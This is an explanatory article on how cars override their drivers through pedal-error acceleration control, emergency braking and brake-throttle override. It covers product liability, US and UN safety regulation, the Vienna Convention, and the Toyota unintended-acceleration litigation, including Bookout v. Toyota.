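# Legal responsibility and safety regulation when a car overrides its driver, for example by disabling the accelerator

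## How a car can overrule its driver, and which laws apply

Many cars can block, limit or counteract what the driver does with the pedals. Some cut engine power when the driver seems to have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Others enforce a speed limit or brake automatically when a crash is imminent. Each is an *intervention*, meaning that a vehicle system overrules the driver's control input.

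A car can hurt people by intervening at the wrong moment or by failing to intervene when the driver needs it to. Two bodies of law apply. Safety regulation sets what a carmaker must show or certify about the car, and what must happen if the car proves dangerous. Liability law determines who pays the injured. Different officials and courts apply these laws using different tests, and a car can meet the requirements of one without meeting those of the other.

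### The accelerator pedal as a request

In older cars, pressing the accelerator pulled a cable that opened the throttle. In almost any recent car, a sensor sends the pedal's position to a control computer, which calculates how much torque the engine or electric motor should deliver. The signal usually travels over two separate circuits so that the computer can detect a fault in one of them. Cruise control, the gearbox and the stability control system also send requests to this computer, and software determines which request prevails. A carmaker can therefore disable the accelerator without adding hardware to the drivetrain, by programming the software to command less torque than the pedal position calls for.

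A car can overrule its driver in four ways. It can *ignore the pedal*, treating a pressed accelerator as though the driver had barely touched it. Acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE) comes close to this: it suppresses acceleration when the system infers that a driver near an obstacle has hit the wrong pedal. The car can *cap power or speed*, so that the pedal works normally up to a ceiling and has no effect beyond it, as some forms of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) do at the speed limit. It can *brake*, adding a force the driver didn't request, as automatic emergency braking (AEB) does by using a pump to build up brake pressure. And it can *refuse to start or drive*, as when an alcohol interlock keeps the engine off until the driver passes a breath test.

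Many of these systems let the driver cancel the intervention, often by pressing the accelerator harder. This is called a *driver override*. The signal is ambiguous in pedal errors, because a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake will also press harder when the car doesn't stop.

Cars that can override their drivers use machine learning mainly for sensing. A neural network trained on labelled images identifies pedestrians, parked vans and speed limit signs in camera images. Other learned models use a cabin camera to estimate whether the driver's eyes are open and where they point, and a carmaker can train a classifier on pedal movements to infer whether the driver pressed a pedal by mistake. Ordinary code with fixed numbers usually then determines the car's response. For example, an emergency braking system may divide the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get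 a time to collision (20 metres at 10 metres per second gives two seconds) and apply the brakes once that time drops below a threshold an engineer has chosen. Fixed rules also tend to govern the speeds at which the system works, how long an intervention may last and how far the driver must push the pedal to cancel it. A simple pedal-error system may need only parking sensors and a limit on pedal travel, with no machine learning.

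In a dispute, an expert witness can read a fixed threshold out of the code and argue that it should have been higher. A learned classifier contains no such line, so the expert has to run it on many examples and argue from its error rate.

### Unwanted and missed interventions

An *unwanted intervention* is an unneeded one, such as braking for an obstacle that is not there. A *missed intervention* is a failure to act when the system should have, or when its maker claimed that it could. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) gives examples of both. Tesla owners sent the US safety regulator 354 complaints of unexpected braking over nine months in 2021 and 2022. In a Texas lawsuit over a missed intervention, a salesperson had allegedly told a customer on a demonstration drive to let the automatic brakes stop the car, but they did not.

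Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. A classifier typically scores how likely it is that the driver has made a pedal error, and the system intervenes when the score is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes the car interfere less with competent drivers but also miss more real errors. Better sensors or training data can reduce both types of error at once, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off for any given system.

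That choice is harder because real emergencies are rare. In an invented example, drivers press the accelerator hard near an obstacle ten million times, and 100 of those presses are pedal errors. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the errors and misfires on only 0.1 per cent of the other presses will stop 99 errors, but it will also cut the power about 10,000 times for drivers who meant to accelerate. If engineers raise the threshold until the misfires fall to about 100, and the catch rate drops to 70 per cent, the system will miss 30 errors. Which setting is safer depends on how much harm a wrong cut does. It does almost none in a parking bay, but in the middle of a junction it could kill someone.

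### Why emergency braking is not "automated driving"

Public discussion of car automation usually uses a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the scale, sorts features by how much of the driving task they perform "on a sustained basis". Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it controls speed continuously while engaged. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged.

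Emergency braking, stability control and lane keeping assistance fall outside this taxonomy because they act only for a moment, in a hazardous situation, and under the standard the human remains the driver throughout. SAE International's *Active Safety Systems Terms and Definitions* (2023) instead places momentary systems at Level 0, and so does the organisation's popular chart, which SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) reproduces. Either way, these systems do not count as driving automation. Speed limiters are less clearly momentary, because a cap can last for an hour, but the driver still steers, watches the road and chooses any speed below the cap. Interlocks are not driving automation either, because they act before driving begins.

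The systems that overrule a driver most bluntly are therefore at the bottom of the scale or outside it, and rules written for automated vehicles often don't cover them. The crash-reporting order that the US regulator issued in 2021, as Robertson describes it, covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which leaves out a car whose only such feature is emergency braking. The levels are also little help in assigning blame. SAE International defines the driver's role by the design of the system, not by what the person does, so somebody whose accelerator is disabled for two seconds is still the driver under the taxonomy.

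### Certification, approval and recall

In the United States, no authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet them. NHTSA checks afterwards by buying and testing cars and by investigating complaints. A carmaker must recall a car that fails to meet a standard or has a safety-related defect. The duty to recall for a defect applies even where no standard covers the system, so it is often the more important of the two for a novel intervention. Robertson mentions a proposal by another law professor, Tracy Hresko Pearl, that Congress let NHTSA approve semi-autonomous systems before sale, which would be a large change from present practice.

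Europe and Japan use *type approval*. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, an authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets "the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements" (reproduced in Eurlexa, 2021). Systems and components can be approved separately. Many of the technical requirements come from UN vehicle regulations, which governments negotiate in Geneva. Britain has its own scheme, but Northern Ireland follows the EU's (Department for Transport, *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*, 2021). In Korea, as in the United States, carmakers certify their own cars.

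In the US, a carmaker can sell a new kind of intervention as soon as it is ready, provided that no standard forbids it, but faces recalls and lawsuits if the system intervenes wrongly. In Europe, the carmaker must first satisfy an authority, which needs a requirement to test the system against. Recalls exist under type approval too, so the two approaches differ in emphasis. A certificate doesn't settle who pays after a crash in either place. US law expressly preserves liability for cars that comply with the standards, subject to *preemption*, the rule that federal law can displace a conflicting state-law claim.

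### Who pays after a crash

Most road accident claims are against drivers and allege negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Robertson cites figures of 5,000 to 12,000 resolved negligence claims against US drivers in each year since 2000, compared with 50 to 200 product liability cases against carmakers. Negligence is harder to judge when the car has intervened. If a car brakes for a shadow, its driver has not obviously been careless, but a driver who runs into the back of it may well have been following too closely.

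The claim against the carmaker is for *product liability*, which in the United States is mostly state law. It depends on a defect in the car, which can be one of three kinds.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design. Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives the example of one car that leaves the factory with prototype braking software instead of the tested version. Liability is strict, so the maker must pay damages even if it took every possible care. Robertson's example of a programmer who types a speed limit of 255 mph instead of 25 might also qualify. However, courts may be reluctant to apply the category to code, since every car of the model has the same mistake.

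A *design defect* is a flaw in the product's plan itself, and most disputes about interventions concern this kind of defect. Under the *risk-utility test*, which most states use in some form, the injured person points to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable harm, and the court weighs the benefit of that alternative against its costs. Under the older *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The older test seems to suit a victim of unwanted intervention, because ordinary drivers expect a car to move when they press the accelerator. It helps less after a missed intervention, where expectations depend on what the advertising promised. However, Robertson, following the torts scholar Mark Geistfeld, writes that courts in consumer-expectations states typically end up doing something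 equivalent to risk-utility.

The trade-off between the two errors makes the risk-utility test hard to apply. The obvious alternative design is a different cut-off, but one that would have prevented this plaintiff's injury might have caused someone else's. A plaintiff has a stronger case with an alternative that lowers both error rates, such as adding radar to a camera-only system, or one that limits the damage when the system is wrong, such as letting the driver override it more quickly.

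Carmakers can respond that a system may reduce total risk even if some drivers misuse it. Robertson quotes an industry observer's example in which 90 per cent of drivers use Tesla's Autopilot well and halve their risk, while 10 per cent use it badly and double theirs. Total risk would still fall to 65 per cent of what it was (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65). She thinks a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a system that is significantly safer overall than a conventional car. That prediction seems right for many cases, but the test compares the system with a reasonable alternative, and a car without the system is only one possible alternative. A braking system that saves a thousand lives could still be challenged as defective if an inexpensive change would have saved a few more.

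The third kind is a *warning defect*, meaning inadequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. A warning in the manual does not always protect the maker. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, the maker must choose a safer design over a warning that would leave much of the risk in place. Warnings are especially ineffective when the car intervenes only briefly. Robertson cites research that people need at least two to three seconds to register that a warning calls for action, and a short power cut may be over by then.

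Proving a defect is often the plaintiff's main obstacle. In some states, a court may infer a defect from a malfunction that does not ordinarily happen without one. Texas generally does not accept that inference, so the plaintiff must identify the fault in software that the maker may protect as a trade secret. States also differ on who must prove that a design was defective. In California, the maker has to justify the design once the plaintiff shows that it caused the injury, while in South Carolina the plaintiff must prove both the flaw and a better alternative.

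When a plaintiff is partly at fault, most states have the jury divide responsibility by percentage. A plaintiff with $100,000 of losses and 30 per cent of the fault recovers $70,000. With 60 per cent of the fault, the same plaintiff recovers $40,000 in some states and nothing in others. States also disagree on whether a plaintiff's carelessness should reduce a strict product liability award, as it does in Iowa but not in Nebraska. Robertson worries that juries will blame the driver for failures the driver could not have prevented, because jurors recognise human mistakes from their own driving. The evidence on this is mixed. In one experiment she describes, sitting judges assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver.

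Brookings expected existing law to handle all this. Robertson largely agrees that it can hold carmakers liable, and she rejects the carmakers' position that the person in the driver's seat bears the whole responsibility. But she identifies a gap in the law that may leave the injured person to bear the loss alone if a system fails in a rare situation that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen, the system has no defect in the legal sense, and the driver wasn't careless.

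### The Vienna Convention and the driver's control

The *Convention on Road Traffic* is an international treaty concluded in Vienna in 1968, long before any of these systems existed. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and every driver to be able to control the vehicle "at all times". Article 13 adds that the driver must be able to perform all the manoeuvres required.

Read literally, that control rule is a problem for a car that ignores its accelerator. One early proposal was to treat any vehicle type-approved under the UN regulations as conforming to the Convention. Germany and France objected that such a general rule would contravene the principles of Article 8, according to UNECE (2010), the UN body that hosts the negotiations. By 2013 carmakers were asking for new wording because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), the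 control rule had raised questions about whether modern driver assistance was compatible with the Convention.

In response, Germany, France, Belgium, Italy and Austria proposed a new paragraph, Article 8(5bis), according to the Dutch treaty series at Officielebekendmakingen.nl. The Treaty Database's *Amendments to Articles 8 and 39 of the Convention on Road Traffic* (2014) gives 23 March 2016 as the date it took effect. The paragraph covers systems that influence the way a vehicle is driven. A system conforms if it meets the international rules on vehicle construction and use, which in practice means the UN regulations. A system that does not meet them still conforms if the driver can override it or switch it off.

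Under the first route, an intervention that a UN regulation permits counts as compatible with the driver's control even if the driver cannot cancel it. A system that no UN regulation covers qualifies only if the driver can override it. A system that fits neither route is not expressly forbidden, but its maker cannot rely on the paragraph and has to argue from the words "at all times" alone.

A later amendment, Article 34bis, treats the requirement of a driver as satisfied while a compliant automated driving system is in use. However, the Convention's consolidated text (Overheid.nl, 2022) limits that term to systems that exercise dynamic control "on a sustained basis", a distinction similar to the one in the SAE levels. Emergency braking and pedal-error systems intervene only momentarily, so they still depend on Article 8(5bis).

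The treaty's reach is also limited. The list of parties in Verdragenbank's *Convention on Road Traffic* includes Germany and, since March 2019, Britain. Korea signed but never ratified, and the United States and Japan are not listed. The Convention binds states and shapes the traffic and vehicle rules they adopt, and an injured person would normally sue under national liability law.

### A power cut in the middle of a junction

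A hypothetical case shows how these rules apply. A driver waits at a side road to cross a main road where traffic moves at 80 km/h. A gap opens, and the driver pulls out and deliberately presses the accelerator hard. The car has a learned classifier that infers pedal errors from how the driver uses the pedals and what the sensors detect ahead. It wrongly classifies this press as a pedal error, and the car cuts power for two seconds while crossing the main road.

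At 80 km/h, an approaching car covers about 44 metres during the two-second accelerator cut. If its driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs roughly 57 metres to stop. The driver stuck across its path has hardly any better options. An override of the cut would have to work within those two seconds, for someone who has just correctly pressed the accelerator and has no reason to expect that the car will not go.

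## Toyota's unintended acceleration cases and the brake that cancels the accelerator

Software that disables the accelerator became standard in American cars because some cars would not slow down. On 28 August 2009, a California Highway Patrol officer was driving a borrowed Lexus ES350, made by Toyota, near San Diego. The car reached the end of Highway 125 at very high speed and crashed, killing four people. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), a proposal for a new rule, reports that investigators found stacked floor mats in the footwell, including an unsecured one of the wrong type, and evidence that the mats had trapped the accelerator pedal. Heat had destroyed parts of the brakes, so the driver had evidently been pressing them. An earlier user of the car had also reported unwanted acceleration, to more than 80 mph.

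Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because of accelerator pedals that stuck or could get caught on a floor mat, and it paid $48.8 million in civil penalties, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Finds No Electronic Flaws in Toyotas as Cause of Unintended Acceleration*. Many drivers suspected instead that an electronic fault had opened the throttle while nobody was pressing the pedal. That suspicion led to a NASA inquiry and years of litigation.

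### How brake-throttle override works

A car's brakes can usually overpower its engine, but only if the driver presses hard and keeps pressing. Most cars of the period used vacuum from the engine's intake to multiply the force of the driver's foot. A wide-open throttle reduces that vacuum, and pumping the brake can use up what is left. Stopping the car may then take many times the usual force. Some drivers told NHTSA that their brakes seemed to have failed, even though the brakes eventually stopped the car.

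*Brake-throttle override* gives the brake priority over the accelerator. The engine computer reads both pedals and, when both are pressed, checks whether the driver plausibly meant to press them together. The check may use the car's speed, the engine's speed, how far the brake pedal has moved and which pedal came first, depending on the carmaker. For example, a driver who brakes and then accelerates at walking pace may be positioning a trailer, while one who brakes hard at motorway speed with the accelerator still down is probably trying to stop. Some systems also wait about a second before overriding the accelerator.

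If the computer detects that the pedals conflict, it ignores or reduces the accelerator input. It may close the throttle, cut the fuel or, in an electric car, reduce the current to the motor. Closing the throttle also restores vacuum to the brakes.

NHTSA tested several of these systems by braking from speeds of up to 99 mph with the accelerator fully pressed. Cars with override typically needed less than 5 per cent more distance to stop than with the accelerator released, and never more than 15 per cent, while cars without it needed about 35 to 70 per cent more. A car that normally stops in 150 metres would therefore need at most about 173 metres with override, and about 200 to 255 metres without it.

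A brake that cancels the accelerator is relatively easy to justify because the driver triggers it by pressing the brake. It needs no camera or learned model. But it doesn't help a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake and presses only the accelerator, as NHTSA acknowledged in a footnote. Later systems, such as Japan's, address that case by using sensors to infer pedal error.

### What NASA and NHTSA found

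At Congress's request, the US Department of Transportation brought in NASA engineers, who spent ten months looking for weaknesses in Toyota's electronic throttle. NHTSA separately reviewed complaints, warranty data and crash investigations. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced the results in February 2011, saying that there was no electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

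Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA study, said an electronic malfunction was an unlikely cause of the unintended acceleration but would not call it impossible, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds*. His team wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Claims Journal (2013) reported that a National Academy of Sciences panel later concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation, but that nobody could exclude electronic or software causes.

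The crashed cars gave stronger evidence of the usual cause. NHTSA inspected 58 vehicles involved in alleged unintended acceleration and set 18 cases aside. Relying largely on event data recorders, it attributed 39 of the remaining 40 to pedal error and one to a trapped pedal.

Toyota's main defence was also that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. A driver who means to brake but hits the accelerator feels the car surge, presses harder and afterwards sincerely reports that the brakes didn't work. Such a mistake can explain a crash in a car with no mechanical fault, and NHTSA had been reaching similar conclusions since it investigated Audi in the 1980s. Critics thought the agency reached them too readily. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a safety-advocacy firm, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how it and NASA had arrived at their results.

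Thirty-nine out of 40 is good evidence that pedal error explains most such crashes. It is much weaker evidence about any particular crash, especially one where physical traces suggest the driver was braking. A fault that affects one car in a million could easily be missing from a sample of 40.

### Bookout v. Toyota

*Bookout v. Toyota* arose from a crash in September 2007, when Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped off a highway exit ramp in Oklahoma. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout survived and could testify, and the car left very long tyre marks that supported her account of trying to stop. Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* described both as advantages that other plaintiffs lacked.

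At the trial in October 2013, her lawyers argued that the throttle could open without the driver and that the car should have had a brake override. Toyota denied any defect. The most damaging evidence came from Michael Barr, a software expert who had read Toyota's throttle code in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements. *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (Selna, 2013), a federal judge's ruling in a parallel case, sets out Barr's theory for the same model of car.

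The engine computer ran many small programs, called tasks. One of them, called Task X in the court papers, calculated how far the throttle should open, monitored for failures and put the car into its fail-safe modes. A software bug or a flipped bit in a memory chip could corrupt the computer's memory and stop a task from running. If Task X stopped, the target throttle angle froze, and the task that should have responded to the failure was no longer running. Toyota had fitted a second processor as a monitor, but Barr found that most tasks could stop without the monitor detecting it. A fail-safe could still take over, but only after the driver had fully released the brake for about a fifth of a second, which someone pressing hard on it in a panic would not do.

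Philip Koopman, another expert for the plaintiffs in both cases, found that the Camry's two accelerator signals passed through a single converter, on the same chip as the monitoring processor. The computer compared the two signals to detect faults, but if the converter failed, they could match and both be wrong.

Barr said afterwards that his team had found a software malfunction that NASA had looked for and missed, one that opens the throttle and that no fail-safe reliably detects (Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) reproduces the statement). His claim was about what the software could do, so the jury had to infer from the tyre marks, Bookout's testimony and the lack of a better explanation whether it had done so on that exit ramp.

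The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and the same to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others, which made punitive damages possible. Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could decide the amount of those damages. The company had won three earlier jury trials, but none of those plaintiffs had alleged the software defect that Barr described, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). The verdict does not bind other courts, and because Toyota settled, no appeals court reviewed the software evidence.

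### The missing override as a design defect

Plaintiffs could point to the override as the reasonable alternative design that the risk-utility test requires, because it was cheap, mostly software, and already in other cars. But the argument works only if the override would have prevented the crash in question.

A California jury rejected the argument the same month. Noriko Uno had died when her 2006 Camry, after being hit by another car, sped the wrong way down a one-way street and into a tree. Her family blamed unintended acceleration and the lack of an override. Shamout's *Toyota unintended acceleration trial centers on braking theories* reported that Toyota's expert told jurors Uno had never pressed the brake, contradicting two experts for her family. If he was right, an override could not have helped her. The jury found that the Camry was not defective and held the driver who had hit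 her wholly liable (The Truth About Cars' *California Jury Finds Toyota Not At Fault In Unintended Acceleration Wrongful Death* (2013)).

The parallel federal case concerned Ida St. John, aged 83, who had stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Columbus, Georgia, in April 2009. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car "just went wild". It crossed the school grounds, struck a tree and hit a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. By her account, she had not touched the accelerator, so there was no conflict between the pedals for Toyota's type of override to resolve.

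Selna therefore ruled that one expert's criticism of Toyota's own override was irrelevant and excluded it. He allowed two other experts to propose a broader override, which would act on the throttle itself and not just on the accelerator signal. Toyota replied that its existing fail-safe would have closed the throttle if St. John had braked. Selna was not persuaded, because this assumed that the fail-safe had worked.

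### Reaching a jury without reproducing the bug

Selna acknowledged that none of St. John's experts could name the defect that had caused her crash, but he held that Georgia law did not require them to. Her estate could rely on circumstantial evidence, particularly because the Camry's engine computer kept no record of software failures. One of the experts complained that Toyota was treating the lack of proof of a failure as proof that none had occurred.

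The ruling limits how far experts can speculate. Carl Muckenhirn, one of the experts, had found a specific bug that would, in certain circumstances, move the throttle's target from idle to 84 degrees. He agreed that it could be tested for, but nobody had done so, apparently because he found it too late, and Selna excluded it. Selna treated random memory corruption differently. The experts counted more than 16 million possible combinations of dead tasks, each with effects that depended on what the car was doing at the time, and he wrote that they could not "be faulted for failing to test the untestable".

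Selna also limited what the experts could tell the jury. They could explain how a task dies and what might follow, but could not testify that this had caused the crash. They had all assumed that St. John was not pressing the accelerator by mistake, and Selna left that question to the jurors. He allowed the claims of design defect and failure to warn to go to trial, but not those of manufacturing defect and negligence.

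Selna's approach lets a jury prefer a fault that nobody has reproduced to a human error known to be common, but the opposite rule would reward a carmaker for building a computer that keeps no record of its failures. The approach also depends on state law. A Texas court might well have stopped the case, because Texas generally does not let juries infer a defect from a malfunction. The approach would probably help less with a learned pedal-error classifier if the car had stored the classifier's inputs, because an expert could test for the fault by running the classifier on them again.

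In January 2026, Nelson Roman, a federal judge in New York, dismissed a driver's claim that a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of a 2021 Tesla. The court held that claims about complex software and vehicle-control systems require expert testimony, and she had offered none, according to Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026).

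Toyota settled the owners' claims for lost value for about $1.6 billion (Claims Journal (2013)). In March 2014 it agreed to pay another $1.2 billion to resolve a federal wire fraud charge, and admitted that it had misled consumers about trapped and sticking pedals. The agreement deferred prosecution for three years and was not based on any defect in the throttle software.

### What a recorder can prove about the pedals

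Most of these disputes are about which pedal the driver pressed, and an event data recorder often provides the best evidence. If the accelerator was down and the brake was not, the likely explanation is pedal error. If both were down, a mat may have trapped the accelerator, or the driver may have had a foot on each pedal. If the accelerator was up but the engine was still producing high power, the electronics may be at fault.

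The readings are coarse, however. NHTSA's recorder rule at the time called for speed, throttle and brake readings twice a second over the five seconds before a crash, so they could miss the fifth of a second on which the Camry's fail-safe depended. The five-second window may also miss the start of a long event like the one near San Diego. The brake reading was only on or off, so it could not distinguish a light touch from a hard push against brakes that had lost their vacuum.

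A more basic difficulty is that the recorder gets its pedal position from the car's own electronics. If the converter that Koopman criticised had failed, a recorder using its output would have stored the wrong position as if it were correct. A reading of full accelerator and no brake is still persuasive evidence for a carmaker if the road has no skid marks and the brakes no heat damage. But when the plaintiff argues that the pedal signal was corrupt, the court needs evidence from outside the electronics, which is why the tyre marks mattered so much in *Bookout*. Later disputes over Tesla crashes have involved far more detailed data, but somebody still has to establish where each reading came from.

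### A standard for engines that race

The federal rule on accelerators, FMVSS 124, dates from the 1970s. It requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal, or when a part of the accelerator control system breaks or comes loose. FindLaw's *Standard No. 124; Accelerator control systems* lists time limits of one second for vehicles of up to 4,536 kg, two seconds for heavier ones, and three seconds in severe cold. The throttle must also have at least two sources of energy, usually springs, that can close it.

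NHTSA extended the rule to electronic throttles, treating wires and connectors like the old cables and levers, but not to faults inside the engine computer. The standard therefore did not cover the memory corruption alleged in *Bookout*, and a Camry could comply and still have the defect that Barr described.

The standard also does not address a car that gives too little power. Its stated purpose is to reduce deaths and injuries from "engine overspeed". NHTSA once advised a manufacturer that a computer that shuts the engine off after a fault satisfies the requirement to return to idle. Losing power halfway across a junction, as the car does in the example at the end of the previous section, would not breach FMVSS 124.

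NHTSA's 2012 proposal would have required every new light vehicle with an electronic throttle to have a brake override that worked at 10 mph and above. With the accelerator held down, the car would have had to stop within 105 per cent of the distance that the braking standard allows. NHTSA also proposed new tests for disconnected throttles, including an option under which a car could keep moving at up to 50 km/h after a fault. The agency recognised that a little remaining power helps a driver get out of traffic, but it set no lower limit, so a complete engine shutdown would still have passed.

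Some of the 37 comments raised the opposite danger. Drivers of manual cars feared that the override would interfere with "heel-and-toe" shifting, a technique that uses the brake and accelerator together. Delphi, a parts supplier, objected to requiring engines to return fully to idle after a disconnection. It suggested capping torque at roughly half the maximum, which would let the driver stop easily while avoiding "a potentially startling loss of engine power".

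NHTSA withdrew the whole proposal in May 2019. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) explains that carmakers had voluntarily put an override in every light vehicle on sale for model year 2018, and that the agency did not expect any of them to remove it. NHTSA also concluded that electronic throttle software had become too integrated with the car's other systems to regulate separately, and it doubted that loose connections were the most important failure. It pointed to ISO 26262, a voluntary engineering standard for managing the risks of electronic failures, but thought it would be hard to turn such guidance on the design process into a test of the finished car.

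Every new light vehicle sold in the United States can be expected to have software that cancels the accelerator, but FMVSS 124 does not specify when that software must or must not act. If the software cuts power at the wrong moment, NHTSA has to rely on its general authority over safety defects, and an injured driver has to prove a defect without a federal benchmark for the override.

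## Japan's pedal-error systems and UN Regulation 175

Acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE) is meant for drivers who press the accelerator by mistake and never touch the brake. A system that cancels the accelerator when the brake is pressed cannot help them. ACPE instead acts when an obstacle is close. Japanese carmakers have sold versions of it for years, and since June 2025 UN Regulation 175 has set out what an approved system must do.

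### How a car infers a pedal error

The car first needs to detect an obstacle. Ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers, often the same ones used for parking alerts, time the echo from a nearby object to measure its distance. Some cars add a camera or radar, which have a longer range.

The second clue is how the driver presses the pedal. A driver pulling away normally eases the accelerator part of the way down, while one who mistakes it for the brake tends to stamp on it. The software can therefore monitor both how far and how fast the pedal moves. In *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の試験法・評価法に係る検討*, Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省) planned its consumer safety test around a press of 400 per cent of the pedal's travel per second, which takes the pedal to the floor in a quarter of a second.

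If an obstacle is in range, the car is stationary or slow, and the pedal movement passes the thresholds, the computer commands less torque than the pedal position would normally produce. Some systems also apply the brakes. The systems have very little time to act, because a car that accelerates from rest at 4 metres per second squared hits an obstacle one metre away in about 0.7 seconds, at roughly 10 km/h.

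Japan's safety ordinance defines the device as one that restrains sudden acceleration when a driver confuses the two pedals, according to the ministry's *道路運送車両の保安基準等の一部を改正する省令案及び道路運送車両の保安基準の細目を定める告示等の一部を改正する告示案について* (2025). No sensor measures what the driver meant to do. As a stand-in for confusion, the tests use a hard press of the accelerator near an obstacle, which a driver can also do on purpose.

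When Japan added pedal-error systems to its consumer tests in 2018, their sensors, control methods and triggers varied so much that officials feared a broad test would mislead buyers, according to the ministry's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置 試験方法の見直しについて*. They chose a narrow test that imitated the crashes existing products could handle. The tester puts a target 0.8 to 1 metre from a stationary car and presses the accelerator fully. Officials intended the scores to familiarise buyers with the technology, not to rank makers' devices.

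Some devices work without detecting obstacles. The ministry's *急発進等抑制装置に係る先行個別認定の追加募集について* (2020), a notice about certifying devices that restrain sudden starts, recognises them as a separate class. Because these devices use only the driver's inputs and the car's speed, they cannot distinguish a driver about to hit a shop window from one accelerating hard into a gap in traffic.

ISO/PAS 19486, a voluntary specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets functional requirements and test procedures for pedal-error acceleration control in cars and light goods vehicles. BSI, the British standards body, lists it as *Intelligent transport systems. Acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE)* and files it under "artificial intelligence" and "learning machines", although the published scope does not require a learned model. The specification has annexes on drivers'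 ages and on how people press the accelerator, according to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards body. A companion test from ISO (2025) covers a stationary car that accelerates into another car.

### From a Tokyo crash to a UN rule

On 19 April 2019, an 87-year-old retired official drove a Toyota Prius through Tokyo's busy Ikebukuro district at up to about 96 km/h. He killed a 31-year-old woman and her three-year-old daughter, who were cycling across the road, and injured several others. He told the Tokyo District Court that the car had malfunctioned and he had not pressed the wrong pedal. The court relied partly on the car's recorded data, found that he had mistaken the accelerator for the brake, and sentenced him to five years in prison in September 2021.

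The Ikebukuro crash made pedal errors a national issue, but Japan was already working on them. In March 2017, two years before the crash, a meeting of vice-ministers had asked for acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE) to be added to the consumer tests. The later UN tests would not have required a car to intervene at Ikebukuro, because they start from standstill or a very low speed, with an obstacle no more than 1.5 metres away.

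Japan proposed an international rule in September 2022, citing its statistics on drivers aged 75 and over. Older drivers there are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. The article also reported British data in which seven out of eight such incidents involved automatic cars. The regulation covers only cars without a clutch pedal, which makes sense because a driver with a clutch can press it to disconnect the engine from the wheels.

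Several countries raised doubts about the proposal in the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. France asked about unwanted interventions. The United States questioned the costs and benefits, and asked why Japan wanted to use the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Sweden asked whether the rules on emergency braking could deal with the problem. The session report accompanying GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022) records these exchanges.

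The UN regulation on emergency braking for cars complicates Sweden's suggestion. It requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking, and gives flooring the accelerator as an example of how to do so. A system that accepts this signal will release the brakes when a driver floors the accelerator by mistake and still needs them.

Germany said that pedal-error systems needed regulation because they could override the driver. OICA, the international carmakers' association, noted that regulators had so far refused to let simple systems such as emergency braking do this, and asked whether guidelines would be enough. Guidelines would have left makers with a legal problem, because Article 8(5bis) of the Vienna Convention accepts a system that the driver cannot overrule only if it meets the international construction rules. A binding UN regulation therefore permits a more forceful intervention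 than guidelines could in countries that are party to the Convention, including Germany.

An informal group began work in March 2023, and its early papers included an overview of Japan's consumer test method (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation in November 2024. It entered into force on 23 June 2025, and 59 parties apply it, including the EU, Britain, Japan and Korea, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175*. Countries that apply a UN regulation must accept approvals issued under it, but they don't have to require ACPE in new cars.

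### What a car must do to pass

In the basic test, the car starts stationary with its brakes on, 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester then presses the accelerator fully. According to the ministry's outline of the rule's current version, *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*, the car passes if it avoids the obstacle. It also passes if it hits the obstacle at no more than 8 km/h, provided that this is at least 30 per cent slower than it would have been going with no obstacle there.

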